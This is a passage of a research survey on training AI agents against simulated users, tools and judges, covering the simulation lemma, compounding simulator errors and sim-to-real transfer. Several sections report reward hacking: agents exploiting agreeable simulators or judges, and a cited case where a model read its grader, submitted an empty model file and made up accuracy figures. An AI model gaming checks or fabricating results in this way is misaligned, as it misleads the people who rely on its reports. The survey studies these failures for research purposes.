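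*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAgent, a system that simulates the tools as well as the user. A strong model invents a task, a set of tools and a workflow, then rewrites the task as a vague request. In one example, the agent is told only that a checkout service is returning errors again. If the agent asks, the simulated user reveals the key facts, which are that a new version has just gone live and that the service is running out of memory.

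Lyu and colleagues justify the hidden facts with an inequality. Let $A$ be the advantage of the agent's action, which averages zero, and let $g$ be the gradient of the action's log-probability, the direction in which the weights would move to make the action more likely. Then

$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[A\,g] \rVert \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(A)\;\mathbb{E}\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

The left side of the inequality is the size of the expected update. If the request spells out the workflow, nearly every attempt follows it, and the agent learns almost nothing, as with a GRPO group whose attempts all succeed. Hiding facts makes the attempts differ. The inequality would support any change that makes easy tasks harder, so it doesn't show that hiding facts is the best choice. But hiding facts does give the agent practice in a skill that service agents need.

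The 15,096 tasks have about four tools each. The system keeps a list of past calls and responses for each task and puts the whole list (about 30 entries on average) in the tool simulator's prompt, so that the same call gets the same answer in different attempts. This removes some of the random variation in reward that would otherwise be credited to skill under GRPO. The method suits tools that only look things up, but the list may supply an out-of-date answer if one attempt checks an order before a return and another checks it afterwards.

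The reward is the average of the share of subgoals completed and the share of required questions asked, and it drops to zero if the agent does something forbidden. It does not penalise unnecessary questions. Since every tool task hides something from the agent, the agent could learn to question the user by habit, much as the search agent in the invented worlds learned to open pages. Lyu and colleagues claimed in January that their 8B to 14B agents surpassed a 32B model on several benchmarks. In the version published in July, they say only that the small models are comparable to some larger ones in certain domains.

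### Measured against people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with people playing the customer. The 451 participants read the same instructions that a simulator would get and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer. The table compares the participants' messages with GPT-4o's.

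| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The score for each comparison is $200 \cdot \min(M,H)/(M+H)$, where $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate, so a perfect match scores 100. GPT-4o gets about 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. An overall index combines such scores with measures of how closely the agent's success rates match those it achieves with people and how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversation match human ratings. Groups of people score 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

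The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching as high as 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers are an "easy mode" because they give all the relevant details at once, tolerate mistakes and rarely express anger.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a less uniform gap between simulated and real customers. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. Simulated customers were again about twice as polite as people and asked about twice as many questions. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three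 of five simulated runs.

The first of these differences is partly due to how the tasks were chosen, since tasks picked because five runs failed would probably do better in a sixth run with the same simulator. That choice can't explain the second difference, because the agent's usual success rate on the retail tasks was about 68%, and a rerun would be more likely to raise the 60% than to lower it.

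A test with simulated customers would also not have shown a gap between speakers of different dialects. The simulated success rate averages exactly 50% because the 18 tasks were spread evenly over six levels of difficulty. The agent reached 50.6% with Americans who speak Standard American English, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants over 55, the difference between the two groups was 19 percentage points.

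Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was to blame in 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, who more often caused the failure themselves. A weakness of both studies is that the human participants were playing a part too, and someone who doesn't own a faulty bottle may forget half of an instruction that a real customer would care about.

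Agents can also score higher with people than with a simulated user. When Qian and colleagues tested their agents with human players in two of the guessing games, the 4B agent's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78 in one and from 0.18 to 0.30 in the other. The simulated player, GPT-4o, had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while the people treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints.

### Making simulated users less agreeable

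More capable models do not reliably simulate customers more realistically. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, general ability predicted similarity to people only within the GPT series. Prompting has had mixed results. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, asking a simulator to be less polite reduced the error for some of the worst-served groups. When Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini, some habits moved closer to human ones, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

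*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates uncooperative customers. They ask for services that the tools don't offer (such as a window seat when the train booking tool can't choose seats), wander off the subject and complain if the agent ignores the digression, lose patience after delays or failures, and send incomplete messages. A developer can turn on each behaviour separately, which helps find an agent's weaknesses but doesn't show how often real customers behave this way.

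Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a simulator, UserLM, on human messages instead. UserLM learned to write a person's messages to an assistant, whereas ordinary chat training teaches a model to write the assistant's replies. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the data came from 384,000 existing conversations. Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants make worse simulators when prompted to play a user. GPT-4o's score in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM played the user.

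A lower agent score doesn't necessarily mean the simulated user is more realistic, since a confused simulator would also lower it. On τ-bench, UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Its overall index was 62.0, lower than that of most general models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM being unable to follow complex role instructions. UserLM was trained on open-ended chats, in which users have no list of private facts to guard.

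In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward the simulator when a judge finds its message hard to distinguish from what the real person, given their history, could have written. In chats and Reddit discussions, this worked better than training the simulator to match the one recorded reply. The Qwen team had found that a similar reward barely worked for tool responses, possibly because a file listing is usually either right or wrong, while several different replies can be equally human.

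### What the agent learns

These comparisons all keep the agent fixed and change the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, instead trained copies of the same 3B assistant against different simulators, with the same judges and algorithm. The conversations were general chat without tools. All the simulators in the main experiment came from one 14B model. Three were prompted to play a user, and the fourth was fine-tuned on human messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

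The table's two middle columns show judges' scores out of 100 when a simulator plays the user at test time. The "later" human-tuned simulator was tuned on WildChat conversations from a different period and was not used to train the assistant. The last column shows how often people preferred the trained assistant to the original one.

| Simulator used in training | Score with a prompted user | Score with a later human-tuned user | Preferred by people |
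|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 68.5 | 61.1 | |
| Prompted to play a user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with a real opening message | 87.6 | 74.7 | not tested |
| Prompted, with a persona | 87.6 | 76.8 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

In the test with people, 283 participants wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side. Training against the prompted user had no detectable effect on their preferences. They often found that assistant stiff, with too many bullet points in its writing. They chose the assistant trained against the human-tuned simulator over the original about eight percentage points more often than chance, though they preferred the original when they wanted something short. Using a larger human-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but using a larger model for the prompted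 user brought no significant gain.

Only the simulator changed in this experiment, so the cause is fairly clear. Suh and colleagues attribute the result to the range of user behaviour the assistant practised with. A prompted user cooperates and replies predictably, so the assistant learns to handle a narrow set of conversations. In conversations with a human-tuned user, the assistant trained with a prompted user fell further behind as the conversation went on.

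It is less certain that the same holds for agents that use tools. The human-tuned simulator made the most difference in creative writing and role play, and no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong. A customer-service task also has a right or wrong result, the final state of the database, which suggests a smaller effect. But the agent first has to get the order number from the customer, and a prompted user is least like a person at this step. Suh and colleagues leave tasks like those in τ-bench to future work.

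*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents against the same user simulator at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random its wording is. Performance declined with the nearly deterministic simulator but not with the more varied one. *LOGIGEN* interprets this as "user-simulator hacking", in which the agent finds phrasings that reliably draw a favourable reply from that simulator. The decline could also come from practising with less variety.

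*Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) found that agents in UserRL's story game exploited Qwen3-8B when it was both the user and the judge. They repeatedly wrote long answers until the model revealed the hidden story or awarded points they had not earned. Their scores dropped when GPT-4o replaced Qwen3-8B.

A similar problem can arise in customer service. Simulators tend to agree with a model's mistakes, and *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can learn to seek this approval instead of completing the task. If the agent returned the wrong item for Mei Davis and told her the return had succeeded, an agreeable simulator might thank it and end the conversation. A program that checks the database would still give a reward of 0, so the risk is greatest when the reward depends on the simulated user's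 satisfaction.

### Training and testing with the same kind of user

Suh and colleagues' results show what can go wrong when the same simulator trains and tests an assistant. All four trained assistants score between 87.6 and 88.7 when tested with the prompted user, about 20 points above the original. One of the four was no better than the original with real people, but a researcher with only the simulated test would conclude that all four are much better with users and that the choice of simulator hardly matters.

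Work on agents often uses similar simulated users for training and testing. In UserRL, agents trained with GPT-4o as the user generally beat those trained with Qwen3-32B, but GPT-4o was also the test user. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this match may explain the advantage. Simia and TRUSTEE both report gains on τ²-Bench, where a language model plays the customer (GPT-4.1 in Simia's tests). The benchmark's tools are ordinary code, so a gain can reflect real improvement in using them, but it doesn't show that the agent copes better with people.

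The choice of simulated user in testing also affects the scores. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer, and success on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Reinforcement learning in simulated environments typically added two or three points on τ²-Bench, so a gain of that size with one simulated customer might not appear with another.

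Testing with a second simulator built in a different way is an easy partial remedy, since the four assistants that looked alike with the prompted user performed differently with the later human-tuned one. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Training a simulator on human data is not a permanent solution either. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on human messages from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and they note that it has to remain realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training.

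## How errors of the simulator and the judge reach the agent

Simulated customers who are easier to deal with than real ones are one example of a more general problem. The agent earns its rewards in a simulated environment but does its work in a real one. The simulator may return a response that the real environment would not, and the judge may reward an attempt that doesn't deserve it. The simulation lemma, a result in reinforcement learning theory, bounds how far such errors can move the agent's simulated score from its real one.

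### The simulation lemma

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002). The lemma compares the value of one fixed policy $\pi$ in the real environment with its value in the simulator. The value $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy collects on average, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. In the real environment, action $a$ in state $s$ earns the reward $R(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The simulator has its own rewards $\hat{R}$ and transition probabilities $\hat{P}$, and the policy's value there is $\hat{J}(\pi)$.

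Two numbers measure the errors:

- $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest difference between $R$ and $\hat{R}$ for any state and action.
- $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest total variation distance between $P$ and $\hat{P}$ for any state and action. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the real shop always accepts a certain return and the simulated shop accepts it 98% of the time, the distance at that step is 0.02.

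If every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

$$\left|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 40 for $\gamma = 0.975$. The reward term grows in proportion to the horizon, and the transition term grows with its square.

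The proof follows the policy for a single step. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the policy's values in the two environments, over all starting states.

1. The immediate rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$.
2. The next states may differ. No state is worth more than $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $\varepsilon_P$ of the probability to other states changes the value by at most $\gamma \varepsilon_P V_{\max}$.
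3. From the next state onwards, the two values differ by at most $D$ again, which the discount reduces to $\gamma D$.

Adding these gives $D \le \varepsilon_R + \gamma \varepsilon_P V_{\max} + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the lemma. The horizon enters the transition term twice because a wrong transition can happen at every step, and each one can affect all the reward that follows.

Published versions of the bound differ in their constants. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the bound above but measures transition error in the $L_1$ norm, which is twice the total variation distance. The transition term in Chen and colleagues' version for DreamGym is twice as large because one step of their proof is looser.

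### Errors over a whole task

Agents that work through language usually receive one reward of 1 or 0 at the end of a task, which makes the bound milder. The future is then worth at most 1 from any state, so the transition term grows with the number of turns and not with its square. To see how, run the same agent in both environments and match up the attempts so that the responses agree as often as possible. At each turn a matched pair diverges with probability at most $\varepsilon_P$. Pairs that never diverge earn the same reward, apart from the judge's errors. Over $H$ turns, the two success rates therefore differ by at most

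$$\varepsilon_R + 1 - (1-\varepsilon_P)^H.$$

Suppose that 2% of the simulator's responses are unfaithful, independently of one another. Then 18% of 10-turn trajectories contain at least one unfaithful response ($1 - 0.98^{10}$), as do 55% of 40-turn trajectories ($1 - 0.98^{40}$). Keeping the 40-turn figure at 18% would require an error rate of about 0.5%, a quarter of the original rate for trajectories four times as long.

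Multiplying the error rate by the number of turns would give 20%, which is close to 18%, and 80%, which is far above 55%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a similar result about the lemma's original bound, which is the best possible linear bound when errors are small but is loose for large errors and long horizons.

Total variation also counts differences in wording that don't affect the agent. If the real shop always uses the same wording, a simulator that gives the right order details in different words counts as completely wrong, even though the agent would act identically. Chen and colleagues avoid this by reducing the real pages to short descriptions like those their simulator writes before comparing the two environments.

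*On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead assumes that small errors in a state have small consequences. One factor in its bound is $1/(1 - \gamma L_f(1 + L_\pi))$, where $L_f$ limits how strongly the next state reacts to a change in the current state or action, and $L_\pi$ limits how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1$, the factor is 10 for a policy that doesn't react to the state ($L_\pi = 0$) and 100 for $L_\pi = 0.1$. For $L_\pi = 0.2$, the bound no longer applies. The assumption suits a robot arm whose position is off by a millimetre better than it suits a shop, where changing the word "delivered" should completely change what the agent does next.

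### Why training makes the errors worse

The lemma covers any fixed policy, but the policy changes during training. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* proves a version in which the transition error is averaged over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the simulator. If the agent starts to spend more time where the simulator is wrong, this average can rise even though the simulator hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning encourages this whenever the simulator's errors increase the agent's reward.

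Suppose a customer wants to return an item and the agent needs her order number, which it can ask for or guess. A real shop rejects nearly every guess, but a simulator told to make up a reasonable result may invent an order for any number it receives. Say that asking leads to a successful return 60% of the time in both environments, while guessing always works in the simulator and never in the shop.

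| Share of attempts in which the agent guesses | Success in the simulator | Success in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before training) | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 96% | 6% |

Before training, the simulator looks accurate to within two points. Each update then makes guessing more common, because guesses earn more reward. A developer who looked only at the simulated score would see steady progress. A judge given the correct order number could catch this particular trick, but only if the developer foresaw it.

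*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an example of model exploitation. Its learned environment was a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average above 750. One network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers. A second network learned from recorded play to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action. A very small controller then trained entirely inside the predicted game.

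According to the retelling in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the controller got a high score in the predicted game by learning to extinguish fireballs, which the real game doesn't allow.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the predicted game more random. The second network produces a probability distribution over possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how often the program samples unlikely ones. A trick that exploits one particular mistake by the network works less reliably when the outcome varies. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a controller trained at a raised temperature survived for an average of 918 steps in the predicted game and 1,092 in the real one. Controllers that did well at higher temperatures also generally did better in the normal setting. A NeurIPS reviewer described the temperature setting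 as a way to avoid cheating, and asked whether adding random noise to a deterministic model would work as well.

The real score was higher because the raised temperature made the predicted game harder than the real one. An error that makes the game harder does much less damage than one that lets the agent win by cheating, although the simulation lemma does not distinguish between them.

Exploiting the simulator's errors may be harder for a language-model agent than for Ha and Schmidhuber's controller in one respect, because the agent receives only the simulator's text, while the controller received the predicting network's internal state as an input. It may be easier in another respect, because the agent's action is part of a language-model simulator's prompt and its wording can influence the output. If the agent writes in a tool call that an order is eligible for a refund, the remark has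 no effect on a database, but a simulator may repeat it as fact.

### Unfamiliar states

Simulators also make more errors as the agent moves away from their training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second form of the lemma that measures the simulator's error on the experience of the policy that collected the data, and adds a term for how far the agent's policy has moved from that policy. This term may be small in the first updates, but successful training increases it.

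The recordings may not resemble the agent's behavior even at the start. For WebArena, Chen and colleagues used successful attempts by the best agents on the public leaderboard, and attempts by a strong agent and by one that acted at random. A 3-billion-parameter agent midway through training behaves like none of these. It makes plausible mistakes, such as opening the right menu on the wrong page, and few of the recordings may show what happens after such mistakes.

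A simulator can also create unfamiliar states itself. In the water-bottle example, the order still appeared as "delivered" after the return, a combination that never occurs in recordings of a working shop. The simulator has not learned how to continue from there, and it may build on the contradiction. Deshpande describes a similar problem on a smaller scale, within a single response, where a left-to-right model bases later words on a mistake it has already written. Masked diffusion models avoid this problem within a response, but they still read their own earlier responses at the next turn.

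Giving the simulator the full history still helps on balance. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 trajectories from several versions of their simulator. The version without the history was much less consistent and often drifted off topic. The version without a reasoning step invented more facts and wrote less informative responses.

De Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026) measured drift directly in robotics in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*. They took a model that predicts a compressed representation of a robot's camera image, ran it on its own predictions, and measured the distance between the predicted and true representations.

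| Frames predicted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth | 1.77 | 3.40 | 6.10 | 11.80 | 16.54 |

Two unrelated states are about 7.4 apart on average, and by 25 frames the prediction was further than that from the true state. Text simulators seem to degrade more slowly. In Deshpande's checks, the share of correct responses fell by only five to seven points between the first turns and the later ones.

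### Errors in the reward

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes reward error as less severe than transition error because the lemma multiplies it by the horizon only once. This difference matters little when the agent receives a single reward at the end. A judge that is wrong about 5% of attempts can then shift the measured success rate by five points, about as much as two or three simulated turns with a 2% error rate each.

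The average also doesn't show where the errors occur. Suppose a judge passes 5% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones, whatever the agent does.

| True success rate | Average reward | Share of rewards that go to failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 51% |
| 20% | 0.22 | 18% |
| 60% | 0.56 | 4% |

On a hard task, half the attempts that GRPO reinforces are failures. Learning still moves in the right direction on average, because the average reward is $0.05 + 0.85p$, which rises with the true success rate $p$. Random errors of this kind slow training and require more attempts.

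Errors that depend on the agent's behaviour do more damage. Suppose the same judge passes 30% of failed attempts when they end with a confident summary. At a true success rate of 5%, adding the summary raises the average reward from 0.09 to 0.33. Without the summary, the agent would need a true success rate of about 33% to earn the same reward, which is far harder than learning to write a summary.

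In Simia, o4-mini both simulates the environment and then judges the attempt. The prompt for office tasks instructs it to look for evidence in the interaction and not to accept the agent's own claim to have finished. But o4-mini wrote much of this evidence itself, including a field in every response that records whether the action succeeded. If it wrongly accepts an action during the simulation, the record it later judges shows that the action succeeded. The prompt also requires a confidence between 0 and 1, but the reward is only pass or fail, so a low-confidence pass earns the same reward as a high-confidence one. DreamGym combines the two roles more closely, since its simulator derives the next state and the reward from the same piece of reasoning.

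**Judges with a list of conditions.** The Qwen team's OpenClaw experiment and SynthAgent both break success into conditions or subgoals. This gives the judge narrower criteria and makes it harder for an agent to earn reward through style. But the judge still relies on simulated text, so it can't detect when a condition is met only because of a simulator error.

A program that checks the final state needs a state to read, which a purely textual simulator doesn't have. When there is a state to check, as in τ-bench, the agent's wording doesn't affect the result. But these programs can test too little, and WebArena's own checker misjudges some tasks.

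### Evidence of reward hacking

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey how models learn to earn rewards without doing the task. They define the gap between what the developer wants and what the evaluator measures as

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y),$$

where $r^*$ is the true value of response $y$ to input $x$, and $\tilde{r}$ is the reward in training. The evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so a sound solution and a fabricated one can score the same, and training favours the cheaper of the two. With a model as the judge, the agent can learn its blind spots and its preferences for length, agreement or an authoritative tone. Programs that check only the final answer leave a different gap, because they reward guesses and invented reasoning too. This is a framework for organising other people's findings, and Wang and colleagues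 call it a hypothesis.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took such shortcuts in a real sandbox with files and command-line tools. Programs outside the sandbox checked the results, and separate rules searched the logs for shortcuts. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in their whole post-training. Each model also attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks.

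In one of Thaman's examples, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and noticed that the script never loaded the model. It then wrote an empty model file and made up the accuracy figures. The script accepted the submission, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed the fabrication. In 72% of the episodes with shortcuts, the model's reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut, often as a practical way to solve the problem.

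Closing off shortcuts, for example by hiding the grader's files, cut the average rate of shortcut use by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without lowering success on the tasks. A simulated environment has no real files for an agent to find or change, which rules out some of these shortcuts, but the agent can try to exploit the simulator itself.

In UserRL's story game, agents hacked the reward by exploiting Qwen3-8B, which served as both user and judge. A simulator can also hack the reward in its own training, as Qwen-AgentWorld did when it learned to praise its output to the judge. If some of that habit survived, the simulator would tell agents that failed actions had succeeded.

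The Simia and DreamGym experiments with simulated tools did not measure the accuracy of the rewards. Li and colleagues could have done so by replaying a sample of the simulated attempts in the real OfficeBench environment, where they also trained an agent, and using its own checks to count how often o4-mini's verdict was wrong. They acknowledge that simulation may introduce a bias relative to real use. GPT-4o rated DreamGym's trajectories for consistency, diversity, informativeness and invented facts, but not for whether the rewards were right. The agents improved on real tests, so the rewards were right often enough to be useful, but that doesn't show how much reward errors limited the improvement.

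Thaman also cites a study of Anthropic's training by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which a model that learned to exploit the rewards of coding environments later showed deceptive and sabotage-like behaviour in some other tests. Certain countermeasures reduced the effect. If something similar happens with simulators, an agent that learns to exploit one could also misbehave in other settings.

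### Remedies and their costs

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from how the simulator learns rather than from a better analysis of the gap, because the lemma's dependence on the horizon is tight. It proposes a minimax objective, which trains the simulator for the worst case instead of the average. A developer who can't retrain the simulator can instead change how the agent uses it.

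In 2019, Janner and colleagues published a method that starts each simulated rollout from a state the agent reached in the real environment and runs it for only a few steps. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, such studies keep rollouts below about ten steps because errors compound. If 2% of the simulator's responses are unfaithful, a five-step rollout has a 10% chance of containing one, compared with 55% for a full 40-turn task.

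A text simulator can easily start in the middle of a task, because the developer can paste the first 20 turns of a recorded attempt into its prompt. But most tasks give a reward only at the end, which a five-step rollout from turn 20 of 40 doesn't reach. Janner and colleagues' method can learn from such short rollouts because it has a second network, a critic, that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. GRPO has no critic. A developer could add one, or have a judge score unfinished attempts, but TRUSTEE's step-by-step scores made its agent worse.

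The critic also needs protection from the simulator's errors. de Freitas and colleagues trained a policy on transitions that their robotics model predicted only one step at a time, using a critic that had learned from real recordings. Average success on three tasks rose from 48.2% to 51.6%. When they also updated the critic on simulated transitions, success on one of these tasks fell from about 91% to 31%, with very large differences between runs. That comparison changed several things at once, but the size of the drop suggests that it is risky to let one flawed model both generate the experience and train the critic that evaluates it.

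Branching from real states made little difference in the same study. Success was 91.2% when every transition started from a recorded state and 90.9% when the model continued from its own predictions. Using the critic to choose better actions, without simulation, gave 89.3%, so the simulated steps added little here.

Real data can correct the agent, the simulator or both. Chen and colleagues corrected the agent with about 5,000 steps of training in the real environment after simulated training. The table shows the average success of the three agents with GRPO.

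| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only, 80,000 steps | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| Simulator only | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| Simulator, then 5,000 real steps | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

On WebShop and ALFWorld, the short real phase added about eight points, and the agents then outperformed those trained only in the real environment. It made no difference on WebArena, where the real environment was unreliable. Chen and colleagues say that the combination consistently beats real-environment training from scratch on WebShop and ALFWorld, but it was slightly behind in three of the twelve comparisons across both algorithms. This approach still needs a working real environment, if only for a short time. The developer could also update the simulator with the agent's new experience, as in Deep Dyna-Q, but each update requires another round of training.

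Retrieving similar past steps, as DreamGym does, takes fewer resources. But retrieval helps most in familiar situations, and an exploit usually leads to an unfamiliar one. If the agent guesses an order number, for example, the most similar recorded step is probably a lookup with a correct number, which would make the simulator more likely to return an order.

Keeping an explicit state, such as the database of a code-backed environment, is the most thorough remedy for contradictions. A guessed order number, for example, would match no record in the database. The survey by Li and colleagues notes that structured records make preconditions and effects easier to track and verify than free text. A program can also check the final state, so an explicit state reduces both transition error and reward error. The drawback is that someone has to write the environment's rules as code, which is work that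 simulators are meant to avoid.

Using a separate model as the judge removes the most direct link between the simulator's errors and the judge's, but requires another model call per attempt. It helps less if the judge reads only the simulated trajectory, which still contains the simulator's false responses. Giving the judge the environment's starting state and rules would let it spot impossible responses and discard the attempt. The judge should ideally come from a different model family than the simulator, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

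Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy of adding random variation makes the simulator less consistent. A simulated customer can phrase her answer differently each time, but a change in an order's price between two lookups is a new error.

### Whether the simulator has to be realistic

Chen and colleagues argue that training data can be useful without being perfectly realistic. De Freitas and colleagues agree that a model can be useful without being a faithful simulator, but they use it only for very short predictions and keep the critic tied to real data.

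Chen and colleagues support their position by proving that the agent's improvement in the real environment is at least its improvement in the simulator, minus a penalty for large policy updates and twice the bound in the simulation lemma. The bound is doubled because errors can make the new policy look better than it is and the old one look worse. The paper concludes that only accurate rewards and consistent transitions matter, and that errors in both can be made very small with little data.

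The theorem still requires a realistic simulator. Its transition error is the largest total variation distance over all states and actions, which is a very strict standard, though it applies to short descriptions of pages and not to their full code. The penalty is also large. In a 10-turn task with one final reward, a perfect judge and an $\varepsilon_P$ of 2%, the agent would have to gain about 37 points in the simulator before the theorem guaranteed any gain in the real environment, even with the milder bound for such tasks. Training can still succeed, since the theorem describes the worst case, but the theorem can't explain why it does.

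An inaccurate simulator can still train a good agent, because training depends on which actions do better than others, not on exact values. A simulator can leave out page headers, invent product names or make every task harder, and the agent will still learn the right behaviour as long as the better action usually earns more reward. A learned simulation of the game Doom, run at a raised temperature, was wrong about the agent's score by 174 steps and still trained a good player. Search agents trained with a crude simulator learned most of what those trained with an accurate one did.

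The guessed order number fails this test although each response looks realistic. The invented order has a sensible price and a valid format, and a judge of realism might rate it perfect, but it leads to a higher reward for the worse action. Fidelity scores that rate responses one by one can miss such errors. A developer who can't get everything right should start with the responses to wrong actions.

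## What carries over from simulation to deployment

Researchers who train agents in simulation usually then test them in what they call the "real environment". This can mean anything from a second language model to a person trying to make a booking, and good results with a language model are only weak evidence that the agent will work well with people.

### What "real" means in the tests

The table sorts the main tests by what answered the agent.

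| What answered the agent | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coded tools and a simulated customer | Simia and TRUSTEE on τ²-Bench | Success rose by about two or three points |
| Software set up for a benchmark | Simia on OfficeBench | Success rose by about seven points |
| Software set up for a benchmark | Chen and colleagues on WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena | Close to real-environment training on WebShop, behind it on ALFWorld, ahead of it on WebArena |
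| Software set up for a benchmark | *Qwen-AgentWorld* on MCPMark | 21.5 before training, 33.8 after controlled simulation |
| A live service | ZeroSearch with Google | Slightly ahead of agents trained with Google |
| A live service | *Qwen-AgentWorld* on WideSearch | Item F1 rose from 34.0 to 50.3 |
| People | Deep Dyna-Q booking cinema tickets | 64% success against 41% without simulated practice |
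| People | UserRL in two guessing games | Higher scores than with a simulated player |
| People | Suh and colleagues' writing assistants | Preferred to the original 58% or 51% of the time, depending on the simulator |

Both tests on live services involve search, where the agent only reads, so a bad query wastes a few seconds but does no damage. The benchmark software does let an agent change files and orders, but they are no real person's.

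The agents tested with people also differed from a working customer-service agent. Deep Dyna-Q chose from a list of symbolic actions, the UserRL agent played games, and the writing assistants had no tools. None of the tests in the table gives an agent both live tools and real customers, as a shop's agent would have.

The Qwen team considers whether its agents' gains could come from exploiting quirks of the simulator, or from answers that leaked through the simulator's instructions. It argues that tests on separate benchmarks with real tools eliminate this concern. These tests do show that the gain on those benchmarks is real, since a trick that works only on the simulator wouldn't raise scores there. But an agent can improve overall and still have picked up a bad habit that made its gain smaller than it could have been.

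Researchers have also done little to measure how closely training environments match real ones. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys checks on the correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity of environments. It describes only the correctness checks as well established, and lists aligning simulated environments with real ones among the field's future directions.

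### DreamGym's two-stage training

The most direct test of transfer is in DreamGym, which trains agents in simulation and then for about 5,000 more steps in the real benchmark environment. Chen and colleagues claim that this improves performance by more than 40% over training from scratch in the real environment, with less than 10% of the external data. They don't name the environment when they make this claim.

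The next table gives the relative improvement over agents that trained for 80,000 steps in the real environment only, calculated from the success rates Chen and colleagues report.

| Agent and algorithm | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
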